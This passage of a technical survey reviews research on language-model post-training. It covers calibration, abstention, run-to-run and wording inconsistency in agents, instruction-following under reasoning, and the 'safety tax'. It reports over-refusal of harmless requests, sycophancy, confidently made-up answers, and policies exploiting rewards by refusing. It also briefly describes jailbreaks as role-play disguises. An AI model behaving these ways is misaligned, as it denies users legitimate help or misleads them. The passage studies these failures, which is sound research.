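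The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about a point. Answers averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for ordinary RL, because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, answers took 113 tokens and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09. Asking the ordinary RL model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did.

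In a separate run on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first used SFT on 500 examples to improve the analyses. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without SFT. They suspect catastrophic forgetting caused the drop. Even the HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

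### Training a model to abstain

Some users would rather get no answer than one with a low confidence rating. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, taught Llama 2-Chat models to abstain, using SFT instead of RL. They sampled several answers from the model to each of 8,000 trivia questions. If enough were right, they trained the model on one of its own correct answers. Otherwise they trained it to say it couldn't answer. This ties abstention to the particular model's ability, whereas Song and colleagues rewarded abstention only on problems nobody could solve.

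They measured prudence, the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it declines, and over-conservativeness, the share of questions it used to answer correctly but now declines. Suppose a model originally gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines 32 of the 40 it got wrong and 6 of the 60 it got right. Its prudence is 80% and its over-conservativeness is 10%. A model that declined everything would score 100% on both.

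Yang and colleagues found that prompting alone was not enough, but their fine-tuning made the models more honest without significantly reducing helpfulness. They called this a low tax. They used supervised fine-tuning on 2023 models, so their result doesn't contradict the losses in mathematics that Song and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning.

Even a perfectly calibrated model gives up some correct answers when it abstains. If it answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it declines every question on which it has a 70% chance of being right. For every 100 such questions, the user avoids about 30 wrong answers but loses about 70 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

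## Inconsistency between runs, wordings and languages

A model can be right most of the time and still be hard to rely on, because users can't tell whether the next attempt will give the same result. Results can change when a user repeats a request, rewords it or adds an instruction. An answer that changes when the user objects is usually a sign of sycophancy. Developers face a similar problem because repeating a training run with a different random seed produces a different model. Each kind of inconsistency has to be measured separately.

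| What changes | What can go wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the same prompt runs again | A task succeeds once and fails the next time | pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed |
| The wording | One phrasing works and a similar one fails | reliable@k, the share of tasks on which the model succeeds under all k wordings |
| An added instruction, such as a word limit | The model sometimes ignores it | Hard accuracy, the share of answers that obey every instruction |
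| The random seed in training | Two models from the same recipe behave differently | The spread of scores across training runs, and the share of questions on which two runs disagree |

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks, introduced pass^k for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Pass@k suits coding, where one success among many attempts can be enough, but an airline's refund agent has to get each customer's request right the first time.

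To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. They then average this share over tasks. For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 for that task is 0.47.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. One that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest has a pass^8 of 0.80. Both average 80%, but the second is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it. These are the lowest and highest values of pass^8 possible for that average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k and at most the average itself.

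*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts at a task only 25% of the time. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts about 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate reliability from ability. The two 80% agents would score 0.64 and 1. The ratio doesn't fully separate the two, because an agent with the same success rate p on every task scores p², which rises with ability.

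*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent by counting the tasks each version solves on every run and applying a McNemar test, which uses only the tasks that one version solves on every run and the other doesn't. Suppose an update adds 12 tasks to those the agent solves on every run and removes 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

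Many evaluations can't detect this kind of inconsistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises papers for reporting only first-attempt success, often from a single run. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models as medical assessment tools, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a single run could have ranked them among the best.

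RL often improves pass^k. In the overtraining experiment, for example, the model came to solve far more of its training problems on nearly every attempt. RL therefore often reduces inconsistency between runs without eliminating it.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

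They ran each task five times and calculated outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task the agent completes half the time scores 0, one it completes 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one it always completes or always fails scores 1. They also tested five rewordings of each task, injected tool faults, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

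Reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changes and the quality of stated confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The measure may also contribute, because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect score, and weak models do this more often. Using only five runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and often split quite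 unevenly.

Where they could, the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token each time, but runs still differed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. In a long task, one different token may lead to a different search or tool call.

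The study's reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on RL, were generally more reliable than the other models, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. This is some evidence that RL doesn't make agents more erratic overall, but the study doesn't isolate RL, because the models differ in size, data and training.

### Steadier answers and less obvious errors

Earlier chat models became less sensitive to wording as developers trained them, but their mistakes became harder to notice. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. The team asked questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, each in 15 natural wordings, and sorted the responses into correct, wrong and avoidant.

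Larger models and those with instruction or feedback training were correct more often and varied less with wording. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving plausible wrong answers instead. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models still failed some questions that people find easy, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on difficult questions.

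Base models' avoidant responses were often just text that didn't answer the question, while the trained models' were more likely to be some form of "I don't know". The fall in avoidance therefore doesn't mean that training removed a tendency to refuse prudently. The study also includes any kind of instruction training, such as the BLOOM models' SFT, so its results can't be attributed to RL alone.

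Zhou and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and later results are mixed. OpenAI's o3 hardly ever declined a SimpleQA question, even though it made up many of its answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

Rewording also remains a problem for some agents. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on reworded τ-bench tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline request in τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start a different web search, and the error then grows.

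Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on groups of ten related prompts. Some prompts rephrased a request, some added a harmless extra instruction, and others changed a detail such as the word limit. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3 8B fail requests it had previously followed.

GPT-5 was the most reliable model. It followed the instructions in 95.9% of the original IFEval prompts, but its reliable@10 was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's relative drop was 54.7%. Part of each drop comes from requiring ten successes instead of one. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently at its original rate, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time, so its failures must cluster on certain tasks. Running one unchanged prompt ten times would help separate the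 effect of wording from chance.

### Instructions lost during reasoning

A reasoning model may solve a problem but ignore a request to answer in fewer than 500 words. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a certain phrase. Hard accuracy is the share of answers that obey every instruction, and soft accuracy is the average share of instructions obeyed. An answer that obeys two of three instructions scores 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy.

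The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3 14B, had a hard accuracy of only 50.7%. To see what training contributed, the researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, using SFT on worked answers from another reasoning model and RL with GRPO. The format reward in the last column was a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer. Each cell gives hard accuracy on the instructions, then average accuracy in mathematics, both in per cent.

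| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL only, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

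Reasoning training usually weakened instruction-following, but most of the differences are small, and a score of 10% on 420 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Only Qwen2.5 7B clearly got worse. SFT lowered its score more than RL did, and RL after SFT changed the score by about one problem. The starting models also followed instructions poorly, so the experiment can't show how much a well-trained assistant would lose.

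The length of a model's reasoning seems to affect how well it follows instructions. Fu and colleagues gave a small model further RL with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.1% and the mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With about 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8%. The researchers suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of Qwen3 32B's reasoning, hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

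GPT-5's high IFEval score shows that a strong reasoning model can follow simple instructions well. It doesn't directly reverse the MathIF result, because IFEval doesn't attach its instructions to hard mathematics problems and OpenAI's earlier training stages aren't available for comparison. Instructions about the reasoning itself are even harder to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason in a given language, format or length. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces.

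### Reasoning in the wrong language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links this to the base model, which was trained on text in many languages, especially those two. The reward covered only the final answer and its format, so it didn't penalize switching languages.

For DeepSeek-R1, the successor, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. Suppose the target is English and a correct answer earns 1 point. A correct solution with half its reasoning in English would then earn 1.5 points in total, and a wrong one entirely in English would earn 1. The correct solution still earns more, but of two correct solutions, the one with more of its reasoning in the target language gets the higher reward.

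DeepSeek reports that the new reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Mathematics scores stayed about level, while coding scores fell a little. *Logic-RL* (2025) found the opposite relationship on logic puzzles, where answers that mixed languages earned lower rewards. A hard puzzle might make a model both switch languages and fail, so this doesn't prove that mixing caused the errors.

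RL can also push reasoning into one dominant language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that as GRPO training continued, models' reasoning reverted to the language most common in pretraining, and performance in less common languages fell severely. Suppose a model uses English and Ukrainian equally often, and solves 60% of problems when it reasons in English and 40% when it reasons in Ukrainian. The average reward is 0.5, so English reasoning scores above average and becomes more common, even though the model isn't directly rewarded for using English. *Think Natively* (2025) counters this by rewarding the model for keeping to the user's language and for reasoning that matches its English reasoning.

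*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two languages it tested. But the models got nearly every question right, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

### How rewards and random seeds cause inconsistency

A reward model's score depends on the text, so two answers with the same meaning can get different scores, and rewording the prompt can change which answer scores higher. RL can turn these small differences into opposite behavior. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a cautious or a direct answer. Under one wording of the prompt, the reward model scores the cautious answer 0.1 higher, and under another it scores the direct answer 0.1 higher. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the cautious answer 88% of the time under the first wording and 12% under the second.

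This is a calculation from the RLHF objective and doesn't show how common the problem is. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreeing with a user's mistake on some prompts and correcting it on others. The order of the answers can also sway model judges. When DeepSeek used a language model to compare answers for its reward model's training data, it asked for four judgements of each pair and put the answers in random order each time. Averaging the judgements reduces the effect of order but doesn't always cancel it, because all four will use the same order for one pair in eight.

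The random seed affects the order of the training data and the answers the policy samples. In SFT the example answers stay the same whatever the seed, but in RL a different sample changes what the model learns next. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing a correct solution, so one training run may reinforce a solution that another run never finds. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the numbers 1 and 2 equally, most runs settled on 1 but some settled on 2.

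Suppose three runs of one recipe, differing only in their seed, score 61%, 64% and 67%. Their standard deviation is 3 points. If two such recipes were each trained three times, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Two training runs can also produce models with equal scores but different abilities. If each model solves 700 of 1,000 questions but only 600 of the same ones, they disagree on 200. Some of this disagreement would appear even if the developer tested one model twice, so the baseline has to be the disagreement between two tests of the same model.

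### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested two versions of this training on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play, to get past a model's safety training.

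The first version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on outputs. The model answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and use SFT to train the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. The second, activation consistency training (ACT), works on activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. It minimises

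E[ ‖ h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖² ]

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the starting model. The average covers all layers and the tokens in the ending that both prompts share.

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well without lowering MMLU scores. BCT worked better against jailbreaks. On one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the share of successful attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across two jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Gemini answered 75.5% of such requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. The researchers chose settings to balance resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests, and added no training examples to prevent needless refusals.

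In BCT, the model writes its own training answers, so they match its current ability. SFT on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than BCT in almost every sycophancy comparison. When the SFT answers came from models only one generation old, the jailbreak results were mixed.

The method also copies any fault in the original answer, so it can make a model consistently wrong or unsafe. To avoid this in the jailbreak tests, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model had refused in their plain form. A model may also learn to ignore details that matter. Consistency training addresses changes in the prompt, so it doesn't guarantee that a long task will succeed on every run.

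### Too uniform and too erratic

A model can use the same metaphor in nearly every poem about time and still fail a booking task on a third of its attempts. Variety in open-ended answers depends on how the model spreads probability over many acceptable responses, while success at a task requires every necessary step to go right. An agent that takes the correct action 99% of the time is almost perfectly predictable at each step, yet completes a task of 50 independent steps without a mistake only 61% of the time.

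The model can also respond the same way every time to one wording but differently to another. For example, it might always compare time to a river when asked for "a metaphor" and to a thief when asked for "an image". A user who repeats either prompt sees no variety. The same pattern makes the model unreliable if one phrasing of a booking request always works and another always fails.

Reducing inconsistency can make a model's output too uniform. A lower sampling temperature makes runs more alike, but it also reduces variety in creative writing. Irpan and colleagues noticed less varied refusals after BCT than after ACT, and suggest that training on exact wording may have narrowed the model's responses. Developers can avoid some of this loss of variety by rewarding a consistent outcome and letting the wording vary. For example, a booking agent should reserve the right flight every time, but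 it can word the confirmation differently.

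## The cost of safety training to reasoning and helpfulness

Consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash much harder to trick, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Other kinds of safety training have the same side effect, and some also lower scores in mathematics and science. Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability the safety tax, a special case of the alignment tax.

### Rewards for answering and for declining

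Safety training usually rewards the model both for doing what the user asked and for declining requests that could cause harm. These rewards conflict when the model can't tell whether a request is harmful. For example, a question about how car thieves work could come from a novelist, a worried car owner or a thief.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses c points for answering a harmful one and gets 0 for declining. If a request has probability q of being harmful, answering earns (1 − q) − qc points on average, which is positive only when q is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, the model does best by declining any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Given 100 requests that each have a 20% chance of being harmful, it declines them all, including about 80 harmless ones. As with sycophancy, a weak KL penalty lets RL turn even a slight advantage for declining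 into near-certain refusal.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's preference data. Contractors chose the more helpful of two answers in one set of conversations, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both could learn both. Some early RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The reward model had learned from the harmlessness comparisons which answers to penalize, but little about how to handle a sensitive request well, so a language model could easily score highly by being evasive.

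### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a benchmark from 2024, contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones. Both kinds are necessary because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts alone. OR-Bench is much larger. It has about 80,000 harmless prompts, which language models produced by rewriting harmful ones, and about 1,000 of these form a harder subset. A model's false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it declines. The rate on these tests overstates how often ordinary users are refused, since most everyday requests don't resemble harmful ones.

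*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several safety-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model. SafeChain, STAR-1, R1-Act and RealSafe-R1 are SFT methods, while the paper's own method, also called SAVeR², uses GRPO after a short SFT stage. The first three columns give false refusal rates on three benchmarks, and the last gives the average safety score on two sets of harmful requests, all as percentages.

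| Version | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3 | 3 | 8 | 52 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 59 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 94 |
| R1-Act | 39 | 35 | 73 | 79 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 97 |
| SAVeR² | 42 | 36 | 65 | 99 |
| SAVeR² with harmless lookalikes | 10 | 18 | 39 | 96 |

The safest versions refused many more harmless requests than the starting model did. But R1-Act was both less safe than STAR-1 and more prone to false refusals, so some over-refusal comes from poor training and doesn't make the model safer. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, with a reward for answering them, cut SAVeR²'s average false refusal rate from 48% to 22% but lowered its safety score by 3 points. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version trained without these prompts, which refused 42% of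 XSTest's harmless prompts.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The researchers trained it on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety preferences, then tested it on unfamiliar prompts, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. These are the results at a low sampling temperature.

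| Method | Ordinary requests refused (AlpacaEval) | Harmful requests answered (BeaverTails) | Harmful requests answered (DataAdvisor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (start) | 1.2% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| PPO | 0.9% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 2.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 0.8% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

PPO and DPO made the model far safer while hardly changing how often it refused ordinary requests. The SFT row is only a baseline, because that model was trained without safety data. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions that don't resemble harmful ones, so the low refusal rates don't rule out the over-refusal that XSTest measures.

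The model trained with DPO was the best at offering constructive alternatives when it refused, but it gave long answers to ordinary questions. The model trained with PPO had the best balance between offering alternatives and being concise.

The researchers had to limit PPO's drift to get these results. False refusals increased steeply when the KL divergence from the starting model rose above 6, so they chose a penalty strong enough to keep the divergence below that level. The increase in refusals may be a form of over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward by refusing in uncertain cases.

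### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI changed what the reward measures for GPT-5, using a method that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's o3 for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material at a distance. The model gave detailed specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a slightly different wording of the same request sounded more suspicious.

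Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The reward is

r = h · s

The reward is h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, each scored from 0 to 1. An answer can earn h either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Suppose full ignition instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance with pointers to professional standards scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance. Adding the scores instead would give the dangerous instructions almost the same reward as the bare refusal, 1.0 compared with 1.1.

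In OpenAI's example, GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, recommended fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Under this method, the model is still meant to refuse when the user says they intend to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also trained two smaller models meant to differ only in their safety training. In both comparisons, safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were substantially more helpful.

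The controlled pair gives better evidence that the change in training helped than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it used to withhold, which could account for part of the extra helpfulness in the production models. The helpfulness scores covered only answers that the grader had judged safe. If one model answered the hardest prompts unsafely, its average excluded them, so the two averages could cover different questions. Every prompt was safety-related, so the experiment didn't test whether the training affected mathematics or coding.

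Other developers have also moved from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training work that makes this change. It also proposes a way to add the explanations and alternatives while the model is running.

### The Safety Tax experiments

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how teaching models to refuse harmful questions affects their reasoning. They trained three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, each with five passes of SFT on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets, SafeChain, in which a long chain of reasoning preceded each response, and DirectRefusal, in which every example had the same short reasoning followed by an immediate refusal.

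Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on GPQA, the science test, followed by the percentage of 1,000 unseen harmful questions that received a harmful answer. The first row shows the Qwen assistant that the researchers treat as the common starting point for the three reasoning models.

| Training | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 |
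| Reasoning model | 58.6 / 60.4 | 55.6 / 50.7 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| then SafeChain | 51.5 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 41.4 / 30.5 |
| then DirectRefusal | 35.4 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 34.9 / 1.2 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but erased all the GPQA gains from reasoning training. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, it lowered s1.1's average from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Qwen assistant had scored before any reasoning training. One likely reason is that every example trained the model to stop thinking almost at once. If so, part of the loss is a habit of stopping early, and the underlying skill may survive. However, short reasoning isn't always damaging. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

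SafeChain reduced both accuracy and harmful answers by less. It lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points and didn't reduce its harmful answers. It lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point, well within the noise. A DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a model loses less accuracy when it is trained on text close to what it already writes. That fits the KL account of forgetting.

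The researchers conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. The experiment is too narrow to support either claim. It used only SFT, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and lower rates preserve more of a model's earlier skills. Its harmful questions included "what is the f word in spanish?", which many people would want an assistant to answer. The experiment did not measure over-refusal, so some of DirectRefusal's apparent safety could be excessive caution.

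### Whether RL costs less

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two reasoning models on the STAR-1 safety prompts with either SFT or RL. For RL they used REINFORCE++, a simplified relative of PPO, with a KL penalty and a general-purpose reward model. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns are percentages.

| Model | Training | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
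|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | none | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| | SFT | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 |
| | RL | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 |
| | SFT | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 |
| | RL | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 |

RL produced the larger safety gain on both models, and its only loss was about a point on GPQA-Diamond for Qwen3. SFT on the same prompts also lost little, at a tenth of the learning rate used in the Safety Tax experiments. The choice of data mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. SFT on another safety dataset, R2D-R1, cut Qwen3's AIME 2024 score from 74.2% to 60.1%.

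Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT harms reasoning by making the model less willing to explore alternatives. On AIME problems, entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT and only to 3.00 after RL. Yet the SFT model in that comparison scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the starting model, so the drop in entropy didn't coincide with worse reasoning there. The paper's main results also don't include a test of over-refusal.

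The *SAVeR²* experiments are less favourable to ordinary RL. Sun and colleagues trained models of three sizes to be safe and averaged their scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 62.1 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

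Models trained with PPO or GRPO, and rewarded only for whether the response was safe, lost ability at every size. At 7 billion parameters, they did hardly better than models trained with SFT. Models trained with SAVeR² lost less because their training included mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems alongside the safety prompts, and because the method removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6%.

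The paper claims to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. But at 7 billion parameters, SAVeR² averaged slightly below the starting model, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The gains at the other two sizes are hard to attribute to the method, because SAVeR² had extra reasoning practice and the starting model did not. That practice alone would have improved scores, which could hide some safety tax. A model trained only on the reasoning problems would be a better baseline.

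*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples once, then trains it on them offline, which avoids the overhead of RL's constant sampling. On Qwen3 0.6B, this produced a safer model than GRPO did, with similar reasoning ability and in much less time, though results from a model that small are weak evidence about larger ones.

### When other training weakens safety

In the Safety Tax experiments, all three reasoning models gave harmful answers more often than the Qwen assistant. The highest rate was 60.4%, compared with 16.7% for Qwen. Much of their reasoning training was SFT on worked solutions, so RL isn't necessary for this loss. Jia and colleagues found a similar difference within one set of weights. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without visible reasoning, and its safety score on prompts about deception was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.90 without. Since the weights are the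 same, the score fell because the long reasoning itself made unsafe text more likely, not because safety training had been erased.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why later SFT can undo safety training. To make room for new text, SFT lowers the probability of whatever the model currently writes. If nearly all of that is safe, the safe answers bear most of the loss. In a simplified version of their formula, this pull on the model's safety is

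−S · Σ pᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σ qⱼ²

S is the probability of a safe answer, and pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities of each next token given that the answer will turn out safe or unsafe. A sum of squares is larger when the probability is concentrated on fewer options. Suppose S is 0.9 and unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If safe answers always start with the same token, the pull is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.08, about a tenth as strong. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore stop refusing more easily than one that refuses in varied ways. The researchers report experiments consistent with this. They also found that a model that had lost its safety training relearned it faster than it had first learned it, so some trace must have remained.

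Training a model on harmless material can make it seem less safe when the real problem is the form of its answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small Llama and Qwen assistants with SFT on school mathematics, science and reading questions. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the answers. Llama Guard rated 27% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as harmful before training on multiple-choice science, and 49% after. But the model had learned to answer with a single letter. It answered many of the unsafe questions that way too, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe.

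The choice of safety test could also reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers on one benchmark and more on another. Refusal rates and safety didn't always change together, because a model can answer an unsafe question without giving harmful information. The researchers recommend checking whether the answers are coherent and how well the model does its intended task before interpreting a safety score.

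Protecting safety during later training can also lower a model's capability scores. SafeLoRA does this by restricting the model's updates to directions associated with its original safety training. On science questions, the safest version of Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% after ordinary training, but its accuracy was 46.3% instead of 55.4%.

### Shifts in other values

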